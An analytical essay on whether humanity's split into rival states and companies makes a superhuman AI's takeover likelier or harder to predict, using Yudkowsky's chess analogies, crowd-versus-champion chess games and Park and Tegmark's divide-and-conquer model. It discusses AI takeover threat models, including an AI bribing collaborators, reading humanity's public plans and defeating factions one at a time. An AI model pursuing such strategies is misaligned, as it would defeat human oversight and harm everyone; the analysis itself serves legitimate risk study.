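# Humanity as a Divided Opponent of a Superhuman AI

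## What it means to predict the winner, and why it matters who the players are

A superhuman AI is one that outperforms the best humans at nearly every task relevant to gaining and keeping power. Some researchers expect that companies will build one, that its goals will conflict with people's, and that it will end up in control of the world. Their argument usually treats the AI and humanity as two players, and its best-known illustrations come from chess. But humanity consists of about two hundred states and many companies, movements and individuals, who compete with one another and have no common authority. This division may make an AI victory more likely, and it may make the outcome harder to predict, but either could be true without the other.

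### Outcome and trajectory

In two blog posts from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained what it means to predict such a winner. Suppose Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a weak chess player, plays Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves himself. Yet he can predict the outcome, a win for Kasparov, with great confidence, even though the trajectory (the sequence of moves) is hard to forecast. In the case of AI, the outcome is who ends up in control, and a side's win probability is its chance of ending up in control.

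Yudkowsky argues that predicting a Kasparov win is more than disguised ignorance because the prediction can be tested. It assigns most of the probability to final positions that are wins for Kasparov, so a draw or a loss would count against it.

Yudkowsky also uses a thought experiment to show that the same uncertainty about moves can go with different expectations about the result. For every position, he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast for each turn is the same for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Kasparov has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed. Yudkowsky can hold these different expectations only because he cannot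 work out the probabilities of whole games. Someone who could would be able to calculate the chance of each result from the move forecasts.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without knowing where the drive begins or being able to predict a single turn, provided that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

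In a later discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, a commenter objected that a fair coin has no intelligence, yet many tosses will come out close to half heads even though nobody can predict a single toss. This is true of coins because nearly every path leads to that result, but other endpoints are predictable because somebody is choosing the path. A driver, for example, will go round a blocked road to reach the same destination. Yudkowsky used both kinds of example when he restated the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Their introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", and the passage that Quirk quotes from it in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* is about a lottery ticket that will almost certainly lose and an ice cube that will melt in hot water, whatever its molecules do on the way. Nobody steers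 the ice cube, but when Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI to a chess engine, the prediction depends on who is steering, how well, and against whom.

Predicting the winner also depends on the goal. Kasparov's goal is known, but Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Book Review*, call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". They claim to know that people would lose control and die, but not what the AI would do with the world afterwards. They reason that almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, and people are using some of both. Jakub Kraus, reviewing their book for Lawfare, explains the comparison with an engine that behaves as if it wanted to win, but regards the book's central thesis as unproven. In a conversation with Jon Bateman at the Carnegie Endowment, Soares said that it is much easier to predict that the thing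 will happen eventually than to say when.

### What comes over from chess

Chess forecasts use Elo ratings, which rise and fall with players' results. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as one half. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives a rating of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen and an estimated 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. With a gap of 696 points, Carlsen's expected score is about 0.018, or one point in 56 games. titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large. The formula gives titotal one chance in 24,000 of beating Carlsen, but titotal remarks that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. When a forecast is nearly certain, most of the remaining risk comes from events that the model leaves out.

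Such a rating also applies only to a particular game and starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* rates AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, at about 3500 and values a pawn at about 200 points. It concludes that AlphaZero would play at around 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. This extends a rule about pawns a long way, and real handicap games might go differently, but the logic is sound. The probability of winning depends on the starting position as well as the two players. The starting point didn't matter in Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport because nobody was trying to stop the car.

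Strength over whole games also doesn't guarantee better judgment in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program's rating more than 800 points above the human record, which means theoretical odds of about a hundred to one in its favor against Carlsen. The paper also describes a position that an ordinary player judges better than Stockfish does. White has extra rooks that can't accomplish anything, and Black can keep moving the king back and forth indefinitely. Stockfish evaluates the position as a win for White until its search reaches the point where the game is drawn because fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move.

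Chess has an agreed start, a recognised end in checkmate, resignation or a draw, and two players. Their goals are strictly opposed, since whatever one player gains the other loses. Of these features, the idea of two players carries over most easily into talk about AI, often through a pronoun such as "we". The sixth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled "We'd Lose", and the first question that its online *Resources for Chapter 6* list as answered in the book is how AI could "beat humanity in a fight".

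The two authors recognize that people quarrel. Their remedy is a treaty under which states would put powerful computing hardware under joint monitoring and halt the development of more capable AI everywhere. This asks humanity to act as one on a single matter before a superhuman AI exists, because they think unity would come too late afterward. A defender of the two-player picture can also argue that it is generous to humanity, since an AI that would beat everyone together would surely beat them apart. That argument is good only if division never helps the divided side, but division might help. An AI would have only one headquarters to deceive or capture under a single world command, but a hundred if it faced a hundred governments that distrust each other.

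### Humanity as a unitary actor

A unitary actor is a party that an analyst treats as having one set of goals and one decision-maker. Analysts of war regularly treat states this way, although cabinets argue. This lets them work out whether a state would rather fight or settle, based on its goals, how it rates its chances and what it would lose in a war. The simplification is reasonable for many wars. A government commands its army, can usually enforce a treaty at home and punishes defectors, so disagreements behind an order may hardly matter once it reaches the front.

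Without such a government, humanity as a whole may have no set of goals. For example, three equally strong groups might have to choose between shutting an AI down, bargaining with it and waiting. The first prefers shutting down to bargaining, and bargaining to waiting. The second prefers bargaining to waiting, and waiting to shutting down. The third prefers waiting to shutting down, and shutting down to bargaining. Two of the three then prefer shutting down to bargaining, two prefer bargaining to waiting, and two prefer waiting to shutting down. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, so there is no answer to what "humanity" wants. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

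Humanity differs from a chess player most plainly in being split into rival factions. A faction is a state, company, movement or other group of people that decides for itself. Factions work against each other as well as against the AI, and their rivalry starts before there is any AI to fight. Mowshowitz notes that some people justify building the AI by saying that otherwise someone else will, and that this other builder will be less safe or will be the one in control. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that all will be well if the best faction wins the race, because they think no faction would control what it had built. If they are right, a company can lose to its human rivals and to the AI in the same year, a result that has no equivalent in chess.

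Some people would also become collaborators, people or factions whose actions help an AI against other people, knowingly or not. An AI with money can bribe or hire people, which a chess player cannot do with an opponent's pieces. Mowshowitz's evidence that an AI can get money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with 250,000 Twitter followers and a crypto wallet nominally worth $51 million. Most of the people an AI hired would not know what they were part of. Collaborators disrupt the chain of command and also make it harder to count each side's forces, because the same engineer or official may help humanity at one moment and the AI at another.

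The contest may also be undeclared, meaning that at least one side does not know it is in a conflict. A player in a board game knows that a game is on and whose move it is, but with AI, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Nobody knows what the point of no return is". They compare this to leaded petrol, which people kept selling for decades despite clear warning signs because the signs fell short of proof. Mowshowitz presumes that many people would suspect something was going badly wrong, but that their suspicion would not change the final outcome much. The three departures reinforce one another here. A unitary actor that suspects an attack can decide to prepare for one, whereas among factions some will believe the warning, others will take it for a rival's trick, and those who profit from the AI will have a reason to call it exaggerated.

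All of this increases the number of possible trajectories, because a forecaster would have to guess more people's decisions. More possible trajectories do not necessarily make the outcome less certain.

### The odds, and uncertainty about the odds

Suppose the AI wins with probability p, and a forecaster announces the probability q. Score the forecast by its squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the AI wins and q² if it does not. (Forecasters call this the Brier score.) The expected error is

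p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The final term disappears when q equals p, so even the best forecaster, who knows p exactly, has an expected error of p(1 − p). This error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9. If division raises the AI's win probability from 0.5 to 0.9, humanity's position becomes much worse and the winner becomes much easier to predict.

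Division can also make the winner harder to predict. If it raises the AI's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected error rises from 0.16 to 0.25. If it raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected error stays at 0.21. When division helps the AI, it makes the winner easier to predict exactly when the AI's chances of beating a united humanity and a divided one add up to more than one. This is always true if the AI would probably beat even a united humanity. If a united humanity would probably hold out, it depends on how much division helps the AI.

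So far the forecaster has known p. In chess that is nearly true, since ratings rest on a long record of games. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superhuman AI, and estimates of p come from arguments, on which people differ. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that AI systems could defeat even a united humanity, while the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks the winner of a war between the two would be hard to predict. Take three invented analysts:

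| | AI's win probability, united humanity | AI's win probability, divided humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Analyst B | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Analyst C | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Division raises the average estimate of the AI's chance of winning, but it also widens the gap between the estimates. Whether it makes the outcome "harder to predict" depends on what the phrase means. Someone who trusts the three analysts equally and has to make a single forecast will use the mean of their estimates, and expects an error of about 0.19 for a united humanity and 0.14 for a divided one. By that measure, the winner is still easier to predict when humanity is divided. But the odds are much less certain, and learning which analyst is right would change the forecast considerably.

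The spread matters most to someone deciding what to do, such as a diplomat considering whether to try to unite humanity. A bettor could ignore it, because all three analysts make the AI the favourite in both columns. By C's figures, uniting humanity would cut the AI's chances of winning from 0.99 to 0.80, which is worth almost any effort. By A's figures, it would raise them from 0.60 to 0.70.

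## World champions against a crowd that votes

Chess players have staged contests that remotely resemble one between a divided humanity and a superhuman AI. Four reigning or former world champions have each played an online game against a crowd that chose its moves by vote. Anatoly Karpov won in 1996, Garry Kasparov in 1999 and Viswanathan Anand in 2024, but Magnus Carlsen drew in 2025. If the stronger player predictably wins, a champion should beat almost anyone in such a crowd, but the crowd can pool its members' knowledge if they can agree on a move.

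### Kasparov against the World

Microsoft hosted Kasparov's game on its MSN site from June 21 to October 22, 1999. Kasparov played White and moved every second day, and the crowd, called the World, had up to a day to answer. Four players aged 14 to 19 coached the World: Etienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz. Voters could back a coach's suggestion or enter their own move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes, according to the rules in Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999). Microsoft counted more than 58,000 voters and participants from more than 75 countries. After 62 moves, 51 percent of the votes were for resigning.

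Far fewer people analyzed the moves than voted on them. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that about 5,000 people voted on a typical move and that 90 to 95 percent of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regulars did most of the respected analysis.

Condorcet, who described the voting cycles in the previous section, also proved a theorem that explains why this matters. Suppose 5,000 voters choose between a sound move and a bad one, and each independently has a 51 percent chance of picking the sound one. The majority will then be right about 92 percent of the time, but only about 8 percent of the time if each voter's chance is 49 percent. So a large crowd magnifies a slight leaning in either direction. However, voters who have all read the same four coaches' suggestions are not independent, and together they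 may know little more than the coaches do.

Krush, who was 15, spent much of her time on the bulletin board and kept a public analysis tree. It listed the plausible moves from the current position, Kasparov's plausible replies to each, and so on, with a verdict at the end of each branch. When somebody found a flaw in a line, she revised the verdict. The tree saved people from repeating each other's work and let an amateur's discovery correct a grandmaster's analysis. It also gave voters a reason to trust her recommendation, since they could look up what was wrong with the alternatives. Her choice won every vote from move 10 to move 50, including one at move 18 when the other three coaches all preferred a different move.

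Krush's influence began with a new tenth move, a queen move that attacked two of Kasparov's pawns. Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, describe how she found it on an old pocket chess set and emailed Pähtz to say that she would propose it. It won the vote narrowly, and Kasparov called it a great move. The organizers then asked the coaches not to coordinate, apparently to get a wider range of suggestions. Marko and Haworth later listed the coaches' excessive independence among the event's faults.

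Even with the tree, some votes were extremely close. At move 36, the only move that the bulletin board thought could still draw won by 37.69 percent to 37.11, a margin of roughly 30 votes if about 5,000 people voted. Such unreliability matters in chess because one bad move can undo fifty good ones. A crowd that picks a sound move 99.9 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of getting through twenty critical votes without a mistake. At 95 percent reliability, that chance falls to 36 percent. When a draw is nearly certain, a small loss of reliability can therefore make the result both worse for the crowd and harder to predict.

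According to The Independent's *Games*, the organizers had scheduled a London press conference for when they expected the game to end, but after 37 moves it was still going. Kasparov said at the press conference that he had no idea how the game would turn out.

### The votes that went wrong

After move 50, each side had a king and a queen. White also had one pawn, three squares from becoming a second queen. Black had two pawns with much further to go. The World's best hope was a draw, which it could get by checking Kasparov's king endlessly, or by giving up its pawns at the right moment to reach an ending White could not win.

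On his next move Kasparov lined up his queen with the World's king, with White's own king between them, so that moving White's king out of the line would give check and gain time. Krush and most of the bulletin board wanted 51...Ka1, moving Black's king out of the line and into the corner. (The dots mark a move by Black, and the letters give the piece and the square it goes to.) But 51...b5, which saved a pawn from White's queen, won the vote by 39 percent to 34. Someone calling himself Jose Unodos claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, so two moves later a New Zealander, Martin Sims, tested Microsoft's claim. He single-handedly produced about 5 percent of the vote for a move that gave away Black's queen for nothing. Slashdot, a technology news site, explained that he had done it by registering many accounts from one internet address.

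The move 51...b5 had also led by about five points, a margin that one determined person could have created by stuffing the ballot, though that doesn't prove anyone did. Microsoft maintained after the game that ballot stuffing had been significant only at move 59, and many people may have voted honestly for 51...b5 out of a reflex to save the pawn.

At move 52 the World had to move its king out of check. Analysts on the bulletin board settled on one square, but two coaches chose another, and the moderator, grandmaster Danny King, leaned toward their choice, which won narrowly. Krush had already lost the previous vote, and her colleagues worried that ordinary voters were becoming less likely to follow the people doing the analysis. A guide for those voters, *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, set out the principles of the ending in thirty steps.

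The failure at move 58 was simpler. Kasparov had pushed his pawn to within two squares of promotion, and the World had to choose between two queen moves, 58...Qf5 and 58...Qe4. The bulletin board had already worked out that 58...Qe4 lost the game. But an email problem delayed Kasparov's move until after Krush had gone to bed, and she had tests at school the next day. When she sent her recommendation of 58...Qf5 that afternoon, no Microsoft staff were available to post it. The site did show Felecan's recommendation of 58...Qf5, but two other coaches backed 58...Qe4, which won the vote by 49 percent to 44.

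Microsoft did not rerun the vote. Angry members of the World then voted to give away their queen, and Microsoft threw out the result because of ballot stuffing, which it had earlier called impossible. Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) described the affair as ending in "chess suicide".

### Could the World have drawn?

Chess players can now answer this exactly with endgame tablebases, computed tables that work backward from checkmate to give the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. No such table covered this seven-piece ending in 1999. Peter Karrer, a Swiss programmer, built a specialized one after the game, and complete seven-piece tables have existed since 2012.

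Marko and Haworth, who could use Karrer's early results, concluded in December 1999 that the World lost the draw at move 54. It played 54...b4, offering a pawn so that its queen could start giving checks. Moving the queen to the middle of the board with 54...Qd5 seemed to keep the draw. Ken Regan, a computer scientist and strong player who had helped the World, first thought that another candidate, 54...Qd3, lost. He later reported on his web page, *Kasparov Versus the World*, that another analyst had found a saving check and that he now believed the move drew. He also suspected that Kasparov had missed a win on move 53. The complete tables don't support that suspicion, but they confirm that both queen moves would have drawn. McShane (2024), in *End of The World*, also reports that 54...Qd5 was enough to draw, according to modern computers.

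These findings undercut the usual account of the game, given in The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025), which blames the mass of voters for ignoring the best advice at a key moment. The voters followed Krush's recommendation when they chose 54...b4. Bacrot had proposed 54...Qd5, and Felecan and Pähtz had proposed 54...Qd3, so all three dissenting coaches were right. By contrast, the position was still a draw after the disputed vote at move 51, and at move 58 it was lost whichever square the queen went to.

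The other failures still mattered, because people don't play as perfectly as tablebases. Kasparov reportedly regarded the rejected 51...Ka1 as a dead draw, whereas the moves the World chose meant it had to find several difficult replies. At move 58 the better queen move would have made him prove that he could win. After 54...b4, a perfect defense could have postponed checkmate until move 137, by Marko and Haworth's count, and Kasparov found no winning route in his analysis straight after the game. So the delayed email probably deprived the World of a real chance, though it did not change the theoretical result.

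Krush's tree made thousands of people act somewhat like a single player, and for forty moves this worked well. Her rating was roughly 400 points below Kasparov's, which would give her an expected score of about 0.09 in an ordinary game against him. With the crowd's help she still had a drawn position at move 54, although later analysis found that Kasparov had missed a win at move 38. But a crowd that trusts one adviser will repeat that adviser's mistakes, even when others suggest better moves. The crowd's discussion was also public, and Kasparov admitted after the game that he had been reading the World's bulletin board. Organizers of some later games put the discussion behind passwords, and humanity might need to do the same if it had to plan against an AI that could read anything public.

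### Karpov, Anand and Carlsen

Karpov's opponents had no time to organize. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996) reports that people had ten minutes to propose each reply, a computer played the most popular one, and an average of about 250 people voted on each move. The crowd resigned after 32 moves and four and a half hours.

Polhill (1996), in *Chess*, a tongue-in-cheek newspaper column, blamed vote splitting. He supposed that at move 5 the strong players had divided their votes between two good moves while the weaker players had united behind a poor one. He gave no vote counts, so this is only a guess about that game, but the same thing happens in elections. If 31 percent vote for one good move, 29 percent for another and 40 percent for a poor one, the poor move wins although 60 percent wanted something better. A second round between the two leading moves would fix this. During Kasparov's game, a volunteer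 ran an unofficial website where people could vote beforehand, which could also help by showing voters which good move had the best chance.

Anand's game shows that neither a larger crowd nor more time is enough to beat a world champion. About 70,000 people took part, more than Microsoft counted in 1999, and Anand checkmated them on move 24. McShane, an English grandmaster, traces the defeat to move 14, when the crowd used its queen to take a pawn. The capture looked attractive because it also defended one pawn and attacked another, but it let Anand's queen begin a decisive attack on the crowd's king. McShane thought Anand chose his opening well, since it led to an unclear position in which the crowd could easily make mistakes. He wrote that he hoped people would not get a vote if aliens ever staked humanity's fate on a chess game.

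Carlsen nearly won quickly too. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that at move 5, 35 percent of the crowd voted for a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and a sound move beat it by only 700 votes. The crowd then became better organized, as members began to watch for moves that might lose the game and tried to agree in advance on replies to moves Carlsen might make. Carlsen said that after he got a slightly better opening and then played imprecisely, they "didn't give me a single chance". The game was drawn when the same position occurred for the third time. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, had expected a lesson in how Carlsen wins a better position and said he never imagined a draw.

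The conditions differed in too many ways for anyone to credit the size of the crowd:

| | Karpov, 1996 | Kasparov, 1999 | Anand, 2024 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | about 250 voters a move | over 50,000 in all, about 5,000 a move | about 70,000 in all | over 143,000 in all, about 16,000 votes a move |
| Time | 10 minutes a move | up to a day a move | 24 moves in about a month | 32 moves in 46 days |
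| Advisers | none reported | four coaches, plus outside grandmasters | promised before the game | five coaches |
| Computer help | no rule reported | no published rules, both sides used programs | no rule reported | no rule reported |
| Result | champion won in 32 moves | champion won in 62 moves | champion won in 24 moves | draw in 32 moves |

Time probably matters a great deal. A champion's advantage over other strong players comes partly from calculating quickly, and it shrinks when the others have a day to move pieces around on a board and look things up. Carlsen's game also used Freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so knowledge of standard openings was much less useful to both sides and an opening choice like Anand's was largely unavailable.

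Computer help could matter even more. Programs were already useful in 1999, but they were poor at the long queen ending. In *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*, Nathaniel Green (2024) describes how much stronger they have become and thinks their main use in such games is catching simple blunders. He adds that when several moves look about equally good, people still have to choose one and persuade thousands of others. By the ratings titotal gives, a crowd that copied Stockfish throughout would be a heavy favourite against Carlsen, but we would learn almost nothing about voting from its success. The crowds of 2024 and 2025 probably did not do this, since a modern program would have flagged as bad both the fourteenth move by Anand's opponents and the move that 35 percent wanted to play against Carlsen. But coaches or a minority of voters with computers could still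 have tipped a close vote.

Four games are also too few to estimate how often a crowd can avoid defeat against a champion. With one draw in four games, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. Even that interval assumes the crowd's chance was the same in every game, which is doubtful given how much the rules changed.

### What the voters did not have to worry about

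The games are more useful for distinguishing the ways a group can fail. Karpov's opponents had a poor method of combining their opinions and no time to improve it. In 1999 the voting system was open to sabotage, and a delayed email kept good advice from the people who needed it. Each fault has a practical remedy that doesn't require anyone to change what they want. Marko and Haworth recommended clearer rules, substitutes for absent coaches, a more secure vote, and an official link between the bulletin board, the coaches and the voters.

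Apart from a few saboteurs, the voters all wanted the same thing. They disagreed only about which move was best, whereas states and companies also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Kasparov could not have offered Bacrot's supporters a private draw while beating Krush's. The saboteurs gained at most some amusement or attention, and no voter could profit from a White victory the way a company might profit from helping an AI. Everybody also knew they were in a game and who the opponent was. A better analysis tree would do little for people who would rather lose together than see a rival win, or who don't believe that anyone is attacking them.

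The rules also hid much of the crowd's division from Kasparov. The World made one move after each vote, and people who had voted against it had to continue from the resulting position. Kasparov had to wait for that move before making his own. Humanity's factions can act without a vote, several at a time and with conflicting aims, and an AI would not have to wait for them to decide.

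## A mathematical model of a divided side: Park and Tegmark

The crowds in the chess games disagreed about moves, but they all played the same pieces. Factions have their own forces, so an opponent can defeat them one at a time, which soldiers call defeat in detail. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, offer a formula for how much this harms the divided side.

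Park and Tegmark, working in MIT's physics department, were concerned with job losses rather than an AI seizing power. Their human side is people who want AI to assist workers, not replace them, including artists, actors and writers who are already losing work. The other side is companies and people who want to deploy AI without such limits. Park and Tegmark wanted to explain why those already losing work get so little help from those who may be next, such as lawyers. They expect people who become economically useless to lose political bargaining power too, which links job losses to the question of who ends up in control.

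### A war as a series of battles

Let the human side have a total strength of 1, shared equally among m parts, and the opponent a total strength of s, shared equally among n parts. Strength includes money, public support and morale. Each battle pits one part against one part, so the opponent's part is sm/n times as strong as the human one. Park and Tegmark turn this ratio into

x = (sm/n)^(1/R),

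and the human side wins the battle with probability 1/(1 + x). The number R measures randomness. When R is 1, a part that is twice as strong wins two battles out of three. As R approaches 0, the stronger part always wins, and when R is very large, every battle is close to a coin toss.

A defeat costs a side one part, which it can win back in the next battle. The war ends when one side has no parts left. Mathematicians know this problem as the gambler's ruin, after two gamblers who bet one coin at a time until one of them has all the coins. The human side's win probability is

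q = (1 − x^m)/(1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) if x = 1.

Suppose a single opponent (n = 1) is twice as strong as the whole human side, with R = 1. A united human side fights one battle and wins with probability 1/3. If it is split into two parts, each is a quarter as strong as the opponent and wins a battle with probability 1/5. After one defeat, the remaining part can win the next battle and recover the loss, which returns the war to its starting point. The human side's probability q of winning the war is therefore q = 1/5 + (4/5)(1/5)q, which gives q = 5/21, or about 0.24. The general formula gives the same answer, (1 − 16)/(1 − 64). The table gives the human side's win probability against a single opponent in this case and two others.

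| Parts on the human side | s = 2, R = 1 | s = 0.2, R = 1 | s = 2, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Park and Tegmark's main theorem, Proposition 1, states that when the opponent is strong enough (large s), q is highest at m = 1 and falls toward zero as the number of parts grows. The result holds even if each side fights better, or worse, on its own ground. With a single opponent and R = 1, q is close to 1/x when x is large. Since x = sm in this case, doubling the number of parts roughly halves the chance of winning. But even a fully united side can have little chance. Against an opponent a hundred times as strong, a united side wins with probability 0.010 and a side with two parts with probability 0.005.

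### Why division sometimes helps

Against an opponent with only a fifth of the human side's strength, three parts do better than one because the side can lose two of them and still recover. The divided side wins only about 62 percent of its battles, compared with 83 percent for a united side, but a united side loses the war with its first defeat. Dividing the side further weakens each part and cancels the advantage. Five parts do no better than one, and ten reduce q to 0.50.

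Extra lives help more when battles are more random, because strength then matters less. Against an opponent twice as strong, two parts do worse than one if R = 1 but slightly better if R = 2. Two parts beat one against a single opponent when s is below 0.5 if R = 1, or below about 2.9 if R = 2. So the strength at which Proposition 1 takes effect depends on how random the battles are, which nobody knows for a conflict with a superhuman AI.

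Division can also make the winner easier to predict while making the war longer and more varied. With s = 2 and R = 1, going from one part to five lengthens the war from one battle to an average of 5.4, but it also raises the opponent's chance of winning from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowers the best forecaster's expected squared error from 0.22 to 0.09. With s = 0.2, going from three parts to ten makes the winner harder to predict, because a likely human victory becomes roughly even odds. Division can also make it matter more whether a forecaster knows R. With s = 2, the estimates of q for R = 1 and R = 2 are 0.08 apart if the human side is united, but 0.22 apart if it has five parts.

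Park and Tegmark's formula assumes that a side survives as long as it has one part left. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reviews a family of models, called Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders distribute their forces over several battlefields. In one variant, the defender has to hold every target and the attacker needs to take only one. The defender's chance of success is the same as if it had a single target and the attacker's forces were multiplied by the number of targets. A defender with twice the attacker's forces succeeds with probability 0.75 with one target, 0.50 with two and 0.20 with five. If one careless company could release an AI that nobody can control, the existence of careful companies would not save humanity, and this variant would describe humanity's position better than Park and Tegmark's formula.

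Dividing the command is also different from dividing the forces. In *The Division of Assets in Multiagent Systems*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) study two commanders who send troops to the same two battlefields without knowing each other's choices, and the enemy meets their combined force. The two can never guarantee a better result than a single commander could, because one person can carry out any plan they might follow. They may do worse, because they can't coordinate the random choices that keep an enemy guessing. But Paarporn and colleagues prove that putting more of the troops under one of the two commanders does not always help. In their numerical search, against an enemy with 50 units, commanders with 15 and 21 units appear to do as well as one commander with all 36, and better than commanders with 10 and 26. A coalition with one dominant member could therefore do worse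 than a more equal one, even though it looks closer to being united.

### Who would pay to unite

Factions that would all gain from uniting may still refuse. In the second half of Park and Tegmark's model, each member of the human side pays a cost c once if the side unites, and receives a benefit b in every later period if it wins. People value later benefits less, at a discount rate of r per period, so the whole stream of benefits is worth b/(e^r − 1) today. If uniting reduces the number of parts from m₀ to m₁, it is worth the cost to a member when

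[b/(e^r − 1)] × [q(m₁) − q(m₀)] > c.

Suppose two parts consider merging against a single opponent twice as strong, with R = 1. Merging raises q by 0.095. If b equals c, a member with a discount rate of 5 percent values this gain at 1.86 times the cost, so it agrees. A member with a discount rate of 10 percent values the gain at 0.91 times the cost, so it refuses. Park and Tegmark call such a member myopic.

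Their other four reasons for refusing also correspond to terms in the inequality:

- Naive members underestimate what the opponent's victory would do to them. Even with a discount rate of 5 percent, a member who thinks b is less than about 0.54 times c will refuse.
- Collaborationists believe they would be better off if the opponent won. Their b is negative, so they refuse even if uniting costs nothing.
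- Defeatists overestimate the opponent. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as strong expects merging to add only 0.005 to q, which at 5 percent is worth about a tenth of the cost.
- Complacent members underestimate the opponent. Someone who puts s at 0.2 thinks that merging would actually lower q, from 0.90 to 0.83.

Complacency can lower the side's chance of winning. If the whole side believed that s was 0.2 and split into three parts, its chance against an opponent whose real strength was 2 would be 0.17 instead of 0.33. But campaigners who correct complacency can go too far. In this example, people expect to gain most from merging when they think the opponent is about twice as strong as they are. The expected gain shrinks as their estimate rises beyond that, so people who become convinced that AI is unstoppable have little reason to unite.

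Park and Tegmark's inequality leaves out free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of a joint effort without contributing to it. They assume that the union needs every member's consent, so a faction that refuses prevents the union and gains nothing from it. Suppose five equal factions face the same opponent, and victory is worth ten times what a faction gives up by joining. If a single refusal keeps all five apart, q stays at 0.10 instead of rising to 0.33, so joining is worth 2.3 times what the faction gives up.

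Suppose four factions unite and fight first, without the fifth. They win their battle with probability 0.29. If they lose, the fifth faction still has a small chance of turning the war around, which raises q to 0.31. By joining, the fifth faction would add less than 0.03 to q, a gain worth only 0.28 times what it would have to give up, so it stays out. Any of the five would stay out if it expected the other four to unite.

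A rule that nobody joins unless everybody joins removes this temptation, but it lets one collaborationist block the union. The rest may also fail to agree, because a member who expects somebody else to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. A side can therefore remain divided even when every member would prefer to unite. The inequality gives the condition under which a union could hold together once everyone expects it, but it doesn't explain how that expectation would form.

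### Putting an AI in the opponent's place

The opponent Park and Tegmark consider is a movement of people, who quarrel, depend on customers and may become whistleblowers. They recommend supporting whistleblowers to divide it. Dividing an AI in the same way would help humans greatly, if they could do it. With s = 2 and R = 1, a united human side wins with probability 0.33 against a single opponent, but 0.80 if the opponent's strength is spread over ten parts. Splitting the human side in two raises this to 0.84. A thousand copies of one AI would probably count as one part if they shared a goal and could coordinate. Several AI systems with different goals might count as several parts, though they could also unite.

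Nobody changes sides in the model. A collaborationist withholds help from the human side but gives none to the opponent, unlike people who actually take an AI system's side. A defeated part drops out of the fighting until its own side wins it back, whereas an AI that captured a company might use its computers, money and staff. If the opponent gained the full strength of each part it defeated, for as long as it held that part, then with s = 0.2 and two human parts, q would be 0.81 instead of 0.90. That is less than the 0.83 of a united side, so division would no longer help even against a weak opponent.

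Everyone in the model also knows that a war is under way and which side they belong to. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) examines what happens without that knowledge. In its model, an attacker has two possible victims, and only the attacker knows how much it would gain from conquering each. It attacks the more valuable one, which can surrender or fight, and the bystander then decides whether to join the fight. Fighting together is better for the victims than surrender, but fighting alone is worse. A bystander who knew it was next would join, and the first victim, expecting help, would fight. Because the bystander sees the fight before deciding, the two fail to fight together only if the bystander thinks the attack may not concern it.

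In one of Park and Tegmark's examples, raising the cost of an attack makes both potential victims less safe. The attacker's possible gain from each target lies between 0 and 1, and the victims know what an attack costs. The bystander would lose 60 percent as much by joining the fight as by being conquered, so it joins only if it puts the chance of being next at 0.6 or more. When an attack costs more, the attacker must have a stronger reason to want its first target, so the attack is weaker evidence that it also wants the other one. At a cost just under 0.25, the bystander would join, so there is no attack. At 0.25, the bystander can reasonably stay out, and the first victim then surrenders. The probability of an attack jumps from 0 to 0.94, and the bystander's own risk of being attacked jumps from 0 to 0.56.

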